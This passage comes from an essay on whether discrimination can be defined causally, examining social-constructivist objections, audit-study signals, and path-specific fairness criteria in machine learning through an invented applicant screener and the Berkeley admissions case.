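The freckles example shows that a decision can depend on a trait without being discrimination. Causation is therefore not sufficient for discrimination, but the opening premise is only that it is necessary. Murder similarly requires causing a death, even though many people cause deaths by accident. Forbidden-influence rules also exclude the freckles case already, because they list race and sex as protected categories but not freckles.

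American employment law raises a different difficulty. As Hu and Kohler-Hausmann note, it also covers practices for which race or sex was "a motivating factor" alongside others, so an employer can break the law even if the decision would have been the same without that factor. A test that compares only decisions misses such factors, as it missed the second applicant's name penalty. But a motivating factor is still a cause, so this is a reason to test scores as well as decisions, not to reject the causal definition.

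Kohler-Hausmann's most practical evidence comes from the courts. In eighteen robbery stings in the federal district that includes Manhattan, none of the 95 defendants was white. The judge refused even to order the government to disclose how it had chosen its targets, partly because the defendants could not point to a comparable white person whom an informant had heard about and the agents had left alone. Kohler-Hausmann, who submitted an expert report in the case, objects that requiring a comparable white person sets no limit on what counts as comparable. Agents can explain away almost any disparity if they may cite a suspect's neighbourhood or criminal record, since both differ by race because of how society treats races. This is a serious objection to using the test without first deciding which differences may excuse a decision, but it doesn't show that discrimination can occur when race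 made no causal contribution.

### Can each part of the model change alone?

An intervention on one variable has to leave every other equation in the model unchanged, which is impossible if two variables overlap in meaning. For example, nobody can set total cholesterol to 180 while LDL stays at 150 and HDL at 50, because those two already add up to 200. The critics are therefore right that it is a mistake to put a category and its constituents in one diagram of an ordinary causal model. But no one concludes from this kind of overlap that cholesterol has no effects. Mossé and colleagues avoid the overlap by placing the category and its constituents on separate levels.

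The philosopher Nancy Cartwright had earlier criticised modularity using the example of a carburettor whose equations for gas flow all depend on one another. Pearl answered that an analyst can represent a hypothetical change in symbols without having a tool that could produce it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the difficulty with social categories isn't a lack of tools. Removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule leaves a hydroxide ion, which behaves differently, so the equations for water no longer apply.

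Their comparison shows that the counterfactual could be hard to work out, but not that it lacks a truth value. Chemists know a lot about what hydroxide ions do, so the question "what would happen if we removed the atom?" has a true answer, even though someone using the equations for water would get it wrong. Likewise, if sex would mean something else in a world where women and men chose mathematics equally often, there would still be a true answer about the admission rates there, though an analyst using today's equations would probably miscalculate them.

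The difficulty also depends on how many people the change affects. If one woman had grown up wanting to study mathematics, sex would still have meant what it means now, and admissions officers would have treated her accordingly. Someone enforcing a forbidden-influence rule wants to know about a particular applicant, though social scientists may, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say of researchers, care about individual cases only as evidence of general relations. Counterfactual fairness involves changing one person at a time in a society that otherwise stays as it is, so Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection is much weaker against it than against calculations that change a whole population.

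For the same reason, the full version of the criterion still works despite some confusion between a category's parts and its effects. Suppose the ten points the first applicant lost are part of belonging to group 1 rather than an effect of it. They still change when the group changes, so the recalculated score is still 72. The distinction matters for a test that changes the group but holds the mark fixed, because that test may keep part of the old category in place.

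### Are the practices part of the category?

The claim that race is socially constructed leaves open what race consists of. Constructivists all reject the historical concept of race as a biological division, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Race* describes, but they can replace it with different concepts.

On a *thin* view, a society sorts people into races by looks and ancestry, and a person belongs to a race simply by having the relevant looks and ancestry. Attending bad schools and facing prejudiced employers are consequences of belonging to that race. On a *thick* view, belonging to a race also consists in having a certain social position and being subject to certain practices.

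| Item | Thin view | Thick view |
|---|---|---|
| Looks and ancestry | Part of the category | Part of the category |
| Names common in the group | Effect | May be part of the category |
| Worse schooling for the group | Effect | May be part of the category |
| One screener's deduction for one name | Effect | Effect, though the general practice may be part of the category |

The third premise requires names and schooling to be inseparable from race, which is true only on the thick view. On the thin view, a model can include race, schooling and names as separate variables. Inseparability is a problem only if the model also includes something the thin view counts as part of race, such as skin tone in a program that analyses photographs.

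Kohler-Hausmann clearly holds the thick view, having denied in the 2019 article that a constructivist can treat race as a matter of skin colour, looks or other signs. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann leave a full defence of constructivism to others, but they argue that a protected category must be more than a trait. Suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This isn't discrimination in the sense that concerns the law, though it may be irrational and unkind. But if society steered people with attached earlobes into the humanities and away from mathematics, rejecting them would be objectionable in the way that sex discrimination is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that belonging to the category would then consist partly in being steered this way.

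Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019) makes a similar case from the design of audit studies. Researchers compare employers' responses to applicants named Greg and Jamal, or Emily and Lakisha, rather than Katie and Claire. If discrimination were only an irrational response to a surface trait, a preference for Katies over Claires would be just as worth studying. Researchers choose the first two pairs because those names are tied to the history of white and Black Americans.

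Both arguments show that social practices explain why some traits deserve protection, but not that the practices are part of the category. If a government began to persecute left-handed people, left-handedness would need legal protection, but being left-handed would still mean preferring the left hand. Someone with a thin view of race can likewise say that race consists of looks and ancestry, and that the surrounding practices make it important.

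People who "pass" are another difficulty for the thickest views. Suppose everyone takes a woman with Black ancestry for white, and she gets the schools, jobs and treatment that white people get. We say that she is passing as white, which implies that she isn't white. If race consisted entirely in social treatment, she would simply be white. On the other hand, some constructivists hold that race "does not travel" beyond the society whose practices gave rise to it, which is easier to explain if those practices are part of race. *Passing, Traveling and Reality*, by the philosopher Ron Mallon, finds that constructivists can answer both puzzles, but with a different account of race for each. Anyone who uses the third premise therefore has to defend a particular kind of constructivism, not just the claim that race is socially constructed.

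A very thick view may also count the wrong that the rule is meant to forbid as part of the category itself. The Phenomenal World essay considers whether part of being Black in the American labour market is being less likely to hear back from employers, even with a résumé that meets the average white standard. If so, being Black can't cause that pattern, because the pattern is part of what being Black is. A defender of the thick view can answer that a general pattern may belong to the category even though no single rejection does. The category could then help to explain a particular rejection, as a glass's fragility helps to explain why it broke today.

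When a driver says "I was not given a traffic ticket because I am white", Kohler-Hausmann takes the explanation to be that whiteness includes a presumption that one is not a criminal and deserves leniency. Kohler-Hausmann adds that "If I had been black, I would have gotten a ticket" is another way of saying how the police treat the two social types. This concession implies that counterfactuals about a single encounter can be true even on a thick view of race. Weinberger, who defends causal tests, also considers them compatible with social constructivism.

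### Diagrams of what a category consists of

Both critics think it is possible to test for discrimination. Kohler-Hausmann calls audit studies important and valuable, and says they can provide evidence of discrimination because most people already agree that Black and white applicants with the résumés in question should get the same response. In later work, *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say they don't think such tests are impossible or misguided, but argue that every test relies on a theory of what race is and a theory of fair treatment.

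They want researchers to state the first of these openly, in what they call constitutive diagrams. A causal diagram of sex might have an arrow from "sex" to "choice of department". A constitutive diagram would instead list the social facts that make sex the category it is, including which subjects people regard as male. Researchers would also use it with a different counterfactual, asking how the social meaning of the group would change if one of those facts changed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this question fits the purpose of discrimination law, which they take to be changing what it means to belong to a disadvantaged group.

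To check the invented screener this way, its designer would first list what makes group 1 the group it is, perhaps worse schools, recognisable names and a general expectation that its members are less able. The designer would then ask whether the screener acts on any of these. It does when it makes the deduction for names, which few people would defend. Without that deduction, the score is just the applicant's mark, which still reflects the worse schools. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that acting on a constitutive feature isn't always wrong, so the diagram doesn't settle whether the screener may use the mark. Deciding that takes a moral theory, which Kohler-Hausmann says has to come from elsewhere.

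The counterfactual about social meaning is harder still to use. Whether members of group 1 would have a different standing if employers stopped penalising their names depends on how a whole society changes over many years. One screener would contribute very little to such a change, and no set of test applications could measure it. Knowing the answer also wouldn't show whether the first applicant's rejection broke the rule. A constitutive diagram can help a designer decide which features need justification, but it can't replace a test of individual decisions.

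The objection can still reveal things that a narrow test misses. Kohler-Hausmann imagines a state nursery programme open only to children who have never worn pink. The rule does not mention sex, so a test that changed only the sex recorded on the application would find no effect. Someone who had listed the social facts that make up being a girl would see the problem, and so would someone applying the full version of counterfactual fairness, if their causal diagram had an arrow from sex to clothing. Both methods require knowing that people dress girls in pink.

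## The reply that tests change signals of the category, not the category

When a researcher changes the name on a job application, nobody's race changes. Holland objected that a person could not have been of another race, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann objected that race could not vary while names and schooling stayed the same. A test that changes only what an employer reads may not need to assume that either is possible. Researchers have developed this idea in three ways, treating the name as a means of changing the employer's beliefs, as a part of race, or as evidence of race.

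### Changing what the decision-maker believes

In Holland's formula, the unit u was the person whose race would have to change. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, instead let u be the decision-maker and the treatment be the decision-maker's perception of the applicant's race. An employer who perceived an applicant as white could have perceived her as Black and still have been the same employer, so Holland's objection about identity no longer applies.

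This also dates the treatment to the moment when the decision-maker first perceives the applicant's race. A researcher can hold fixed what happened before that moment, but not what the perception may have altered. Kohler-Hausmann gives the example of a lawsuit in which the US government accused a North Carolina sheriff's office of discriminating against Latino drivers. The judge faulted the government's expert for not comparing drivers who had behaved alike towards the deputies. But the deputies observed that behaviour after seeing the driver, so the driver's perceived race could have affected both how the encounter went and what the deputies recorded.

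In the invented screener, the applicants' marks come before the screener reads their names, so the account holds the marks fixed. The ten points that members of group 1 lost at school therefore don't count against the screener. Greiner had already argued in *Timing Is Everything* that this approach works "only if we're willing to exonerate the decision maker" for earlier events. Employment law usually doesn't hold an employer responsible for what a school did. But if a university's female students showed less interest in sports, we might still not let it spend less on women's sports, since earlier stereotyping probably shaped their interests.

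The account needs a specific decision-maker. Greiner (2006), in *Causation and Manipulation, V*, accepted that it works for a jury or a single firm but not for "the public", which has no single moment when it first perceives a candidate's race. The account therefore can't define the effect of a candidate's race on an election. Kohler-Hausmann adds the case of police commanders who decide which neighbourhoods to patrol. They already know the racial make-up of every neighbourhood, so none of their decisions includes a moment when they first perceive it.

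Weinberger thinks the account also requires details that don't matter. If a new name gets an applicant an interview, we needn't know how many people sat on the hiring committee or when each noticed the name. "Perception of race" also can't replace "race" throughout a causal model, because this employer's perception didn't affect the applicant's schooling. Software adds another difficulty, because the screener takes off five points for certain names but may contain nothing that counts as a perception of the applicant's group.

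### Changing one element of a bundle

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, keep race as the cause but divide it into elements, such as skin colour, name, dialect and neighbourhood. Researchers pick an element that is relevant to their question and can change. They can then expose people to a racial cue, or compare members of the same racial group who differ in some element. Wasow and Sen (2025), in the lecture *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, cite evidence that skin tone explains more economic variation than racial and ethnic categories do in Haiti, but less in Guatemala. "The effect of race" may therefore depend on which element one studies.

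Someone writing a forbidden-influence rule could list the elements of the category and forbid each from affecting the decision. Kohler-Hausmann objects that the bundle-of-sticks metaphor treats the elements as independent, as if changing one would leave the effects of the others unchanged. Mossé and colleagues give an example of how this could fail. An experiment might flood a city with so many applications from people called Jamal that it changed how common people think the name is among Black people, which would change the name's role in what race is in that city. They add that researchers running a small experiment can safely ignore this effect.

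Weinberger objects that the bundle account doesn't explain how researchers choose the names. In a well-known experiment that found more callbacks for white-sounding names, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan began with birth records, then surveyed people to find out which race they associated with each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately African American names, because respondents didn't recognise them as such. If a name only had to belong to the bundle, Maurice would have done as well as Jamal. The researchers needed names that conveyed information about race, so it makes more sense to treat the name as a proxy for race than as a piece of it. Sen and Wasow come close to agreeing in a passage that Kohler-Hausmann quotes, where they describe what the experimenter changes as a signal, because nobody can directly control what the employer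 perceives.

### Changing a signal as the category would have changed it

Weinberger's own account has three variables: the category C, a signal S and the outcome Y. To find out whether C influenced Y, the experimenter proceeds as follows:

1. Find a signal that reliably tracks the category outside the experiment, so that people in category c have the signal s and people in category c′ have s′.
2. Leave the person's category as it is, and hold fixed any features that the decision-maker may fairly consider.
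3. Change the signal from s to s′, the value it would have had if the category had been c′.
4. Compare the outcomes.

In symbols, the experimenter measures

$$Y_{S=s'} - Y_{S=s}, \qquad \text{where } s = S_{c} \text{ and } s' = S_{c'}$$

The subtraction involves only changes to the signal. The category comes in when the experimenter decides which two values to compare.

An ordinary intervention on S would cut it off from its causes. If an experimenter drew every applicant's name from a hat, names would no longer carry information about race. Weinberger's experimenter breaks the link between race and name for one application, since the applicant remains Black when "Jamal" becomes "Greg". But the experimenter relies on that link to choose the new name, so the result counts as an effect of race rather than of names.

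In the screener, C is the group A, S is the name cue N, and Y is the score. Since N = A, an applicant from group 1 would have had N = 0 in the other group. Changing N from 1 to 0 removes the five-point penalty, so the applicant with a mark of 62 goes from a score of 57 to 62. A different screener might take five points off anyone whose surname begins with K. Changing that letter would also move the score by five points, but we would learn nothing about the influence of group, because the letter is equally common in both groups.

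Changing one signal often isn't enough. Suppose the form also lists a college that reveals the applicant's group, and the screener takes off five points if either the name or the college points to group 1. An applicant from group 1 with a mark of 62 then scores 57. Changing only the name leaves the score at 57, and a tester who stopped there would conclude that group made no difference. Changing both the name and the college raises the score to 62. Weinberger therefore requires the experimenter to change enough signals to account for all of the influence under test.

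Sometimes circumstances hide a signal, so researchers can test its influence without altering it. Weinberger cites a study in which Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared police traffic stops by day and by night. They assumed that officers can't see a driver's race in the dark before making a stop, so a larger racial disparity in daylight would be evidence that officers use race to decide whom to stop.

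Weinberger compares race to the authenticity of a painting to show that something can be socially constructed without consisting of its signals. Buyers pay far more for an original than for a nearly indistinguishable forgery because of how our society values art. No one can turn a forgery into an original, but a researcher could list an original as a forgery and see how much less buyers offered. The false listing is informative because listings are normally reliable, so the painting would have had that listing if it had been a forgery. But being listed as authentic isn't what makes a painting authentic. Weinberger thinks race is likewise a status that a society takes people to have, whatever cues others use to detect it. Weinberger concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because it is much clearer what makes a painting authentic than what makes someone belong to a race.

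The comparison also raises the question of whether an employer racially discriminates by rejecting a white applicant whom the employer wrongly takes to be Black. Weinberger describes a view on which this isn't racial discrimination, because the applicant isn't Black, and admits that the view may be controversial. The legal scholars Angela Onwuachi-Willig and Mario Barnes hold that it is, because the wrong lies in acting on what people associate with a race, whoever the victim is. Such cases aren't rare. In Wasow and Sen's table of surnames, about 90% of people called Washington are Black and about 5% are white, so a penalty for that name would also fall on some white applicants. Someone writing a rule for a screener can avoid the dispute by forbidding the penalty whatever the applicant's race.

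### The Royals' capes

Kohler-Hausmann had already argued that experiments on signals do not show what people's responses to those signals mean. On an imaginary island, everyone is either a Royal or a non-Royal. Royals wear purple capes, carry sticks and hold the best jobs, and non-Royals step off the pavement to let them pass. A visiting anthropologist could ask whether people would have stayed on the pavement if the person approaching had lacked a cape and stick. According to Kohler-Hausmann, the anthropologist would not learn from the answer that stepping aside is a form of debasement rather than a sensible way of sharing a narrow pavement. People respond to the cape because it marks a Royal, and understanding that requires studying the island's whole social order.

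Weinberger replies that the anthropologist should dress a non-Royal in a cape and give her a stick. If other non-Royals now make way for her, then being a Royal affects how people are treated on the pavement. The experiment works only if the disguise is convincing, since a neighbour who recognised her would not step aside. The result wouldn't show why Royals are privileged or whether the law should intervene. But someone unsure whether the islanders treated the two groups differently would need such a test.

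This is a good reply for forbidden-influence rules. Whoever writes a rule that names a protected category has already decided that the category's social meaning matters, and the remaining question is whether a particular decision depended on the category. Weinberger adds that the law generally lets an employer reject someone out of simple dislike. Legal protection against racial discrimination therefore requires a way to tell a rejection because of race from a rejection because of dislike, and it is hard to see how to do that without asking what would have happened otherwise.

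### When a name changes how the rest of the application reads

Changing the name on an application leaves every other word the same, but the employer may understand those words differently. Kohler-Hausmann gives the example of a high school diploma. An employer who believes that schools in Black neighbourhoods are worse may value the same diploma less when the applicant is Black. The researcher could list a well-known, mostly white school on both applications, but the employer may then make other assumptions about how the Black applicant got there. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that no credential is neutral between Black and white applicants.

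In *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* (2024), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann develop this into a general argument. They imagine a society that believes in witches. Officially, a witch is anyone who weighs less than a duck, but people recognise witches by their warts and pointed hats. An anthropologist called Ursula shows people a woman who moves her lips and waves a small stick, with and without the hat and warts, and records whether they scream. The viewers may see a witch casting a spell in one case, and a lady waving a branch and talking to herself in the other. If so, the hat and warts have changed what they think she is doing as well as who they think she is, and the experiment doesn't simply compare reactions to the same behaviour by a witch and by an ordinary woman.

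Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that race works in the same way, and that the usual notation hides it. Let D be a prosecutor's perception of an arrested person's race, where b stands for Black and w for white, and let X be that person's record. Researchers usually define the average effect of perceived race as

$$E[Y(D=b,\ X=x) - Y(D=w,\ X=x)]$$

which presents the record as the same thing in both cases. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann replace X with a variable DX, the record as the prosecutor understands it given the person's race:

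$$E[Y(D=b\ \ DX=bx) - Y(D=w\ \ DX=wx)]$$

DX isn't a product of two numbers. They compare it to the word "effect", which we don't read as an "e" and a separate "ffect". Making two files alike in one respect can make them differ in another. A prosecutor who knows that Black people face a higher risk of arrest may be surprised by a record with no arrests if the person is Black, but not if the person is white. If both people were arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, the prosecutor may find the white person's presence there unexpected.

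Hu and Kohler-Hausmann support this with findings from psychology. They cite Kunda and Thagard (1996) for the finding that people are more likely to see a push as violent when the person pushing is Black. Freeman and colleagues (2011) found influence in the other direction, with people more likely to classify someone as white in high-status clothes and as Black in low-status clothes. Eberhardt and colleagues (2004) describe influence in both directions, with social groups and concepts bringing each other to mind. Other studies that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite found that distinctively Black names lead people to form beliefs about an applicant's social class and criminal record.

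The evidence about names is the most directly relevant to résumé tests. The finding about pushing concerns an ambiguous act, and a test mark is probably less ambiguous, though an employer may still wonder what explains it. Together, the studies make it implausible that a name conveys only race.

The counterfactual about the name can still be defined. Suppose the screener takes a tenth off the marks of applicants with a group 1 name, instead of five points. A mark of 62 then counts as 55.8, and a mark of 55 as 49.5. The name now changes what each point is worth, which is a crude version of what Hu and Kohler-Hausmann describe. We can still say that with another name the scores would have been 62 and 55, but we can no longer give a single figure for the effect of the name that holds for every mark.

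The argument is more damaging to the claim that the test isolates race. Suppose an employer turns Jamal down because the name suggests poverty. Someone who thinks beliefs about poverty are part of perceiving race will count this as an effect of race, while someone who thinks they are separate will call it a flaw in the experiment and look for names that suggest the same class. Weinberger admits that the signal account can't settle the disagreement, because experimenters have already taken a view on how race differs from class by the time they choose the names.

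Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also deny that a difference in outcomes is enough to show discrimination. Suppose prosecutors charge white people more often than Black people with the same number of previous arrests. On the usual definition, this is discrimination against white people. But if the police arrest Black people more readily, a prosecutor might reasonably give each arrest of a Black person less weight. Whether that is discrimination depends on how prosecutors ought to read such records, which we can't learn from the experiment.

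### Signals or parts of the category

Mossé and colleagues agree that causal tests can detect discrimination, but doubt that Weinberger has answered the argument from modularity. Weinberger's model contains both race and names, so it must be possible to change either without thereby changing the other. Names must therefore be signals of race, not parts of it. The same goes for anything else on the application that might be part of race, such as a university or signs of social class. If all of these are signals, race consists of little more than looks and ancestry, which is the thin view. They worry that Weinberger has therefore rejected the thick view that gave rise to the problem, without showing that causal tests are compatible with it. They make a similar complaint about Greiner and Rubin, because if race is bound up with names and education, the perception of race will be bound up with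 the perception of those things.

Weinberger can answer part of this objection. Even on a thick view, people don't usually change their race by putting another name on a form. A society's naming customs could be part of what race is in that society while the name on a single application is only evidence of the applicant's race. Similarly, the cape in Kohler-Hausmann's story only indicates a status that depends on much else. If the island's law instead made anyone who put on a cape a Royal, dressing a non-Royal in one would change her status, and the experiment would no longer test signals.

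A tester also doesn't need the whole model, only knowledge of which names are common in each group and how the employer responds to them. Birth records and surveys show which names are common, and the tester can observe the employer's response without changing anyone's race. This is enough to enforce a rule against penalising names associated with a group. To say further that the applicant's race caused the rejection, Weinberger needs race to be distinct from its signals, and on the thickest views of race it may not be. Mossé and colleagues also cite the psychological evidence as a reason to doubt that even a name is ever an isolated signal.

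### How many signals there are to change

Weinberger's account is weakest when the signals can't be listed. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics put on a play in which a man spoke Hillary Clinton's words and a woman spoke Donald Trump's, each copying the original gestures. Many in the audience liked the male "Clinton" less than the real one, and wondered why he smiled so much. This doesn't show that Clinton's sex had not counted against her, because people judge a smile differently in a man and in a woman. The actor could have smiled less, but then his other gestures would have needed adjusting too, and there is no obvious place to stop. Weinberger thinks that as the list of signals grows, the question of how people would have treated Clinton as a man becomes hard to distinguish from the question of how they treat politicians of each sex in general.

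The same thing can happen in a job interview. If an employer prefers a white candidate because a Black candidate told an "inappropriate" joke, race may still have mattered, because whether a joke seems acceptable depends partly on who tells it. A decision can also exclude a racial group without any signal of race reaching the decision-maker, as when a bank refuses loans in certain postcodes. Weinberger sets such cases aside as more complicated.

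The account works best for a particular decision about one person, made from a written application that reveals the category in only a few places. A screener that reads a name, a college and a mark fits this well. A screener that scores a recorded interview is closer to the audience at the play.

Even with the simple screener, the experimenter has to decide which signals of group to change, and knowing what signals group isn't enough to decide. The mark, like the name, carries information about group, because members of group 1 lost ten points before they applied. If the experimenter changed both, the test would give the same verdicts as counterfactual fairness. Weinberger holds qualifications fixed on the moral assumption that an employer doesn't discriminate merely by considering them.

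## The reply that only some causal paths are forbidden

Weinberger assumes that an employer may consider qualifications. This is a moral assumption, and many machine learning researchers write such assumptions into the causal diagram. Their rules forbid a category's influence along some paths and allow it along others. In the invented screener, group affects the score along two paths, through the name and through the mark, and whoever writes the rule can forbid either or both.

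Nabi and Shpitser's *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (2017) gives the example of an agency that hires construction workers. An applicant's sex shouldn't affect the decision directly or through the number of children the applicant has. But sex also affects results on a test of physical strength, and the agency can reasonably require strength. An accountancy firm couldn't justify using the same test, because its work doesn't require strength, so no single list of forbidden paths works for all employers.

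### Giving the category two values at once

Statisticians call a variable that lies on a path between a cause and its outcome a *mediator*. An *indirect effect* passes through the mediators in a diagram, and a *direct effect* bypasses them. Write Y(a, m) for the outcome when an intervention sets the category to a and the mediator to m. The *controlled direct effect* holds the mediator at a single value m for everyone:

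$$\text{CDE}(m) = E[Y(1, m) - Y(0, m)]$$

The *natural direct effect* instead gives each person the mediator value they would have had in one of the categories, here category 0:

$$\text{NDE} = E[Y(1, M(0)) - Y(0, M(0))]$$

The term Y(1, M(0)) is a *nested counterfactual*. It sets the category to 1 for the direct path but gives the mediator the value it would have had if the category were 0. Pearl introduced this definition in *Direct and Indirect Effects* so that analysts could separate the paths without setting the mediator to the same value for everyone. Nabi and Shpitser think it matches the appeals court's question about a change in the employee's race alone, because it changes the category but keeps the qualifications the person has under their actual category.

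The two definitions give different answers when the category changes how much the mediator counts. Suppose the name is the direct path in the version of the screener that deducts a tenth of the mark from applicants with a group 1 name. The controlled effect is then 5 points at a mark of 50 and 7 at a mark of 70. For the first applicant, the natural effect is 6.2 points if we keep the mark of 62, but 7.2 if we use the 72 the applicant would have had in group 0. A rule that allows effects up to some size must therefore specify which group supplies the baseline.

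A *path-specific effect* extends the idea to any choice of paths. The category takes one value along the chosen paths and another everywhere else. In the original screener, with its five-point deduction, suppose that a rule forbids only the path through the name. For the first applicant we use the name from group 0 and the mark from group 1:

$$Q(1) - 5N(0) = 62 - 0 = 62$$

The actual score is 57, so the forbidden path accounts for five points of influence. The same method can divide the ten points that members of group 1 lost before applying. Suppose again that they lost four because of how teachers reacted to them and six because of where their families lived.

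| Forbidden paths | First applicant (actual score 57) | Second applicant (actual score 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Through the name | 62, invitation | 55, no invitation |
| Through the mark | 67, invitation | 60, invitation |
| Through the name and teachers' reactions | 66, invitation | 59, no invitation |
| Through the name and the neighbourhood | 68, invitation | 61, invitation |
| All paths | 72, invitation | 65, invitation |

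The first row is the name-only test and the last is counterfactual fairness, so both are special cases of a path rule. For the second applicant, the verdict depends on which paths the rule forbids, so the rule's author has to choose them. Specifying the paths removes much of the ambiguity in "had the applicant belonged to the other group".

Forbidding "direct" effects isn't enough, because whether an effect is direct depends on which variables are in the diagram. The screener has no input for group, so group has no direct effect on the score in a diagram that includes the name. If an analyst leaves the name out, the same five-point deduction becomes a direct effect of group.

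### Four versions of the rule

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus and colleagues give two ways to specify which paths are forbidden. On the skeptic viewpoint, every path from the category to the decision is suspect unless it passes through a *resolving variable*, one that the category influences in a way we accept. On the benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a *proxy*, such as a name, that should not affect the decision. If the mark is a resolving variable, a screener that scores people by their marks alone is acceptable on the skeptic viewpoint, even though group affects the marks.

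For proxies, Kilbertus and colleagues require that the distribution of predictions stay the same whatever value an intervention gives the proxy. If the proxy doesn't affect the other inputs, leaving it out is enough. But if the teachers took off the four points in reaction to pupils' names, a screener that ignored names would still pass on that penalty through the marks. To remove it, the builder has to use the score Q + 4N, which uses the name to cancel its earlier influence. Since interventions on names are easier to make sense of than interventions on race, the proxy test largely avoids Holland's objection. But like other tests of a whole population, it can miss individual changes that cancel out.

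Nabi and Shpitser fit a model to the data as closely as possible while keeping the average effect along the forbidden paths within chosen bounds. They tested the method by predicting which criminal defendants in Florida would reoffend. They allowed race to have an effect through prior convictions but forbade its direct effect. Without the constraint, changing race from white to Black along the direct path multiplied the odds of being predicted to reoffend by 1.3. When they required this figure to lie between 0.95 and 1.05, accuracy fell from 67.8% to 66.4%. Leaving race out instead lowered it to 64.0%.

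Their method has a drawback when a forbidden path runs through a useful feature. New applicants come from the actual, unfair world, so the method averages over the features that the forbidden paths affected instead of using each person's recorded values. If the rule forbade influence through the mark, the screener would have to average over marks, and our two applicants would get the same score.

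Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, object that this throws away legitimate information. They want each person to get the decision they would have received had their category been different along the forbidden paths. To find that decision, they use the three steps for computing a counterfactual, but change the category only on the forbidden links. For our applicants, this gives corrected marks of 72 and 65, which removes the effect of group and keeps the difference between the two people.

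Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, split the gap between groups into direct, indirect and spurious parts. Their direct effect is a nested counterfactual averaged over the people who actually belong to one group. The spurious part comes from a common cause of the category and the outcome. In their example, a company hires only people with higher education, and in that society education makes people less religious. The difference in hiring rates between believers and non-believers is the largest possible, but changing an applicant's religion would not affect whether they are hired.

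Whether the company has done wrong is a separate question. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) notes that causal definitions of fairness permit such gaps because the category doesn't cause them. Zhang and Bareinboim still count spurious paths as a possible form of discrimination. Someone who agrees with them needs a rule about outcomes as well as one about forbidden influences. Separating the direct, indirect and spurious effects is useful either way, since they can offset each other. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) gives a small example in which the direct effect lowers women's chances by a sixth and the spurious effect raises them by a sixth. It also notes that the indirect effect still mixes fair influences with unfair ones.

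| Version | What it limits or measures | Whom it compares | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilbertus and colleagues | Influence through proxies, or outside resolving variables | The whole population | Choose weights that cancel the influence |
| Nabi and Shpitser | Average effect along forbidden paths | The whole population | Fit the model under a constraint and average over affected features |
| Chiappa and Gillam | Effect along forbidden paths | Each individual | Correct the affected features |
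| Zhang and Bareinboim | Direct, indirect and spurious parts of a gap | Members of one group | Calculate each part separately |

### Was Berkeley's admission gap discrimination?

Berkeley admitted women at a lower rate than men, but the gap vanished within departments. Pearl interprets the direct effect of sex on admission as intentional discrimination and treats the effect through choice of department separately. We would get the controlled direct effect by having everyone apply to the mathematics department and changing only the sex on their forms. For the natural direct effect, we would let people apply where they like before changing their forms.

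An imaginary university with two departments reproduces Berkeley's admission rates. The first department admits 60% of its applicants and the second 20%, regardless of sex. If 60% of men and 37.5% of women apply to the first, the university admits 44% of men and 35% of women. Changing the sex on a woman's form would not change her chance of admission, so the direct effect is zero. If women chose departments as men do, their admission rate would rise to 44%, so the whole nine-point gap is an indirect effect. Chiappa and Gillam consider the effect through department choice "not unfair" in the Berkeley case, and the university would comply with a rule that allowed that path.

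We can't tell from the calculation whether to allow the path from sex through department to admission. Suppose the university had kept the second department small because women preferred it. The percentages and the path would be the same, but most people would no longer think the path innocent. Anyone who calls department a "resolving variable" therefore has to defend that decision with other facts.

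Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that because department choice is part of what sex means socially, separating the two doesn't separate discrimination from something more innocent. They draw the same conclusion about the usual distinction between intentional discrimination and practices that merely have unequal effects. They also doubt that it helps us judge actual admissions to know how women would fare if both sexes applied to mathematics at the same rate.

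Their objection has more force against the indirect effect than the direct one. The rise to 44% depends on the assumption that women as a group could choose differently while departments went on admitting people as before. An experimenter could test the direct effect just by changing the sex on a form, without altering anyone's career plans. The equal rates within departments are evidence that this effect was small, provided that the men and women who applied to each department were otherwise comparable. But a small direct effect addresses only the complaint that admissions officers treated women's forms differently, not the complaint that the university was wrong to build on the way society steers women away from mathematics.

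### Who is Jamal's counterpart?

Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019) concludes that causal facts can't determine how to correct a person's features for a counterfactual. Its example is Jamal, a Black student with a grade average of 3.7 at Pomona, a mostly Black high school. His white counterpart, Greg, might also have a 3.7 at Pomona. If we adjust for the gap between Black and white pupils at that school, Greg might have a 3.9 there. If we adjust for the national gap, he might have a 3.82 at Diamond Ranch, a mostly white school nearby. Both gaps are real, so the facts allow either adjustment.

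However, a gap between group averages isn't the same as an effect on Jamal. The correction should equal the number of grade points he lost through the forbidden path, and we have no reason to expect any of those averages to give us that number. The difficulty is partly a lack of evidence and partly a choice of paths. We must decide whether Greg goes to the same school before we can ask about his grades, and a rule that only requires us to "remove the unfair effects of race" doesn't specify whether he does.

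The essay also suggests that the method may be circular. If a path rule yields decisions we approve of, we conclude that we chose the right paths, and if it doesn't, we choose others. The choice of paths then depends entirely on our moral judgments about outcomes. But a causal test can show whether names affect a particular screener's decisions, which we can't learn just from believing that they shouldn't. A rule written in advance also applies to cases that nobody has yet judged. The essay is right that the diagram itself gives no reason to forbid a path.

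### Can the paths change separately?

Counterfactual fairness can tolerate some confusion between a category's effects and its parts, but a path rule is more demanding. It requires us to change the category's influence on the name without changing its influence on the mark, which makes sense only if the two influences can vary separately.

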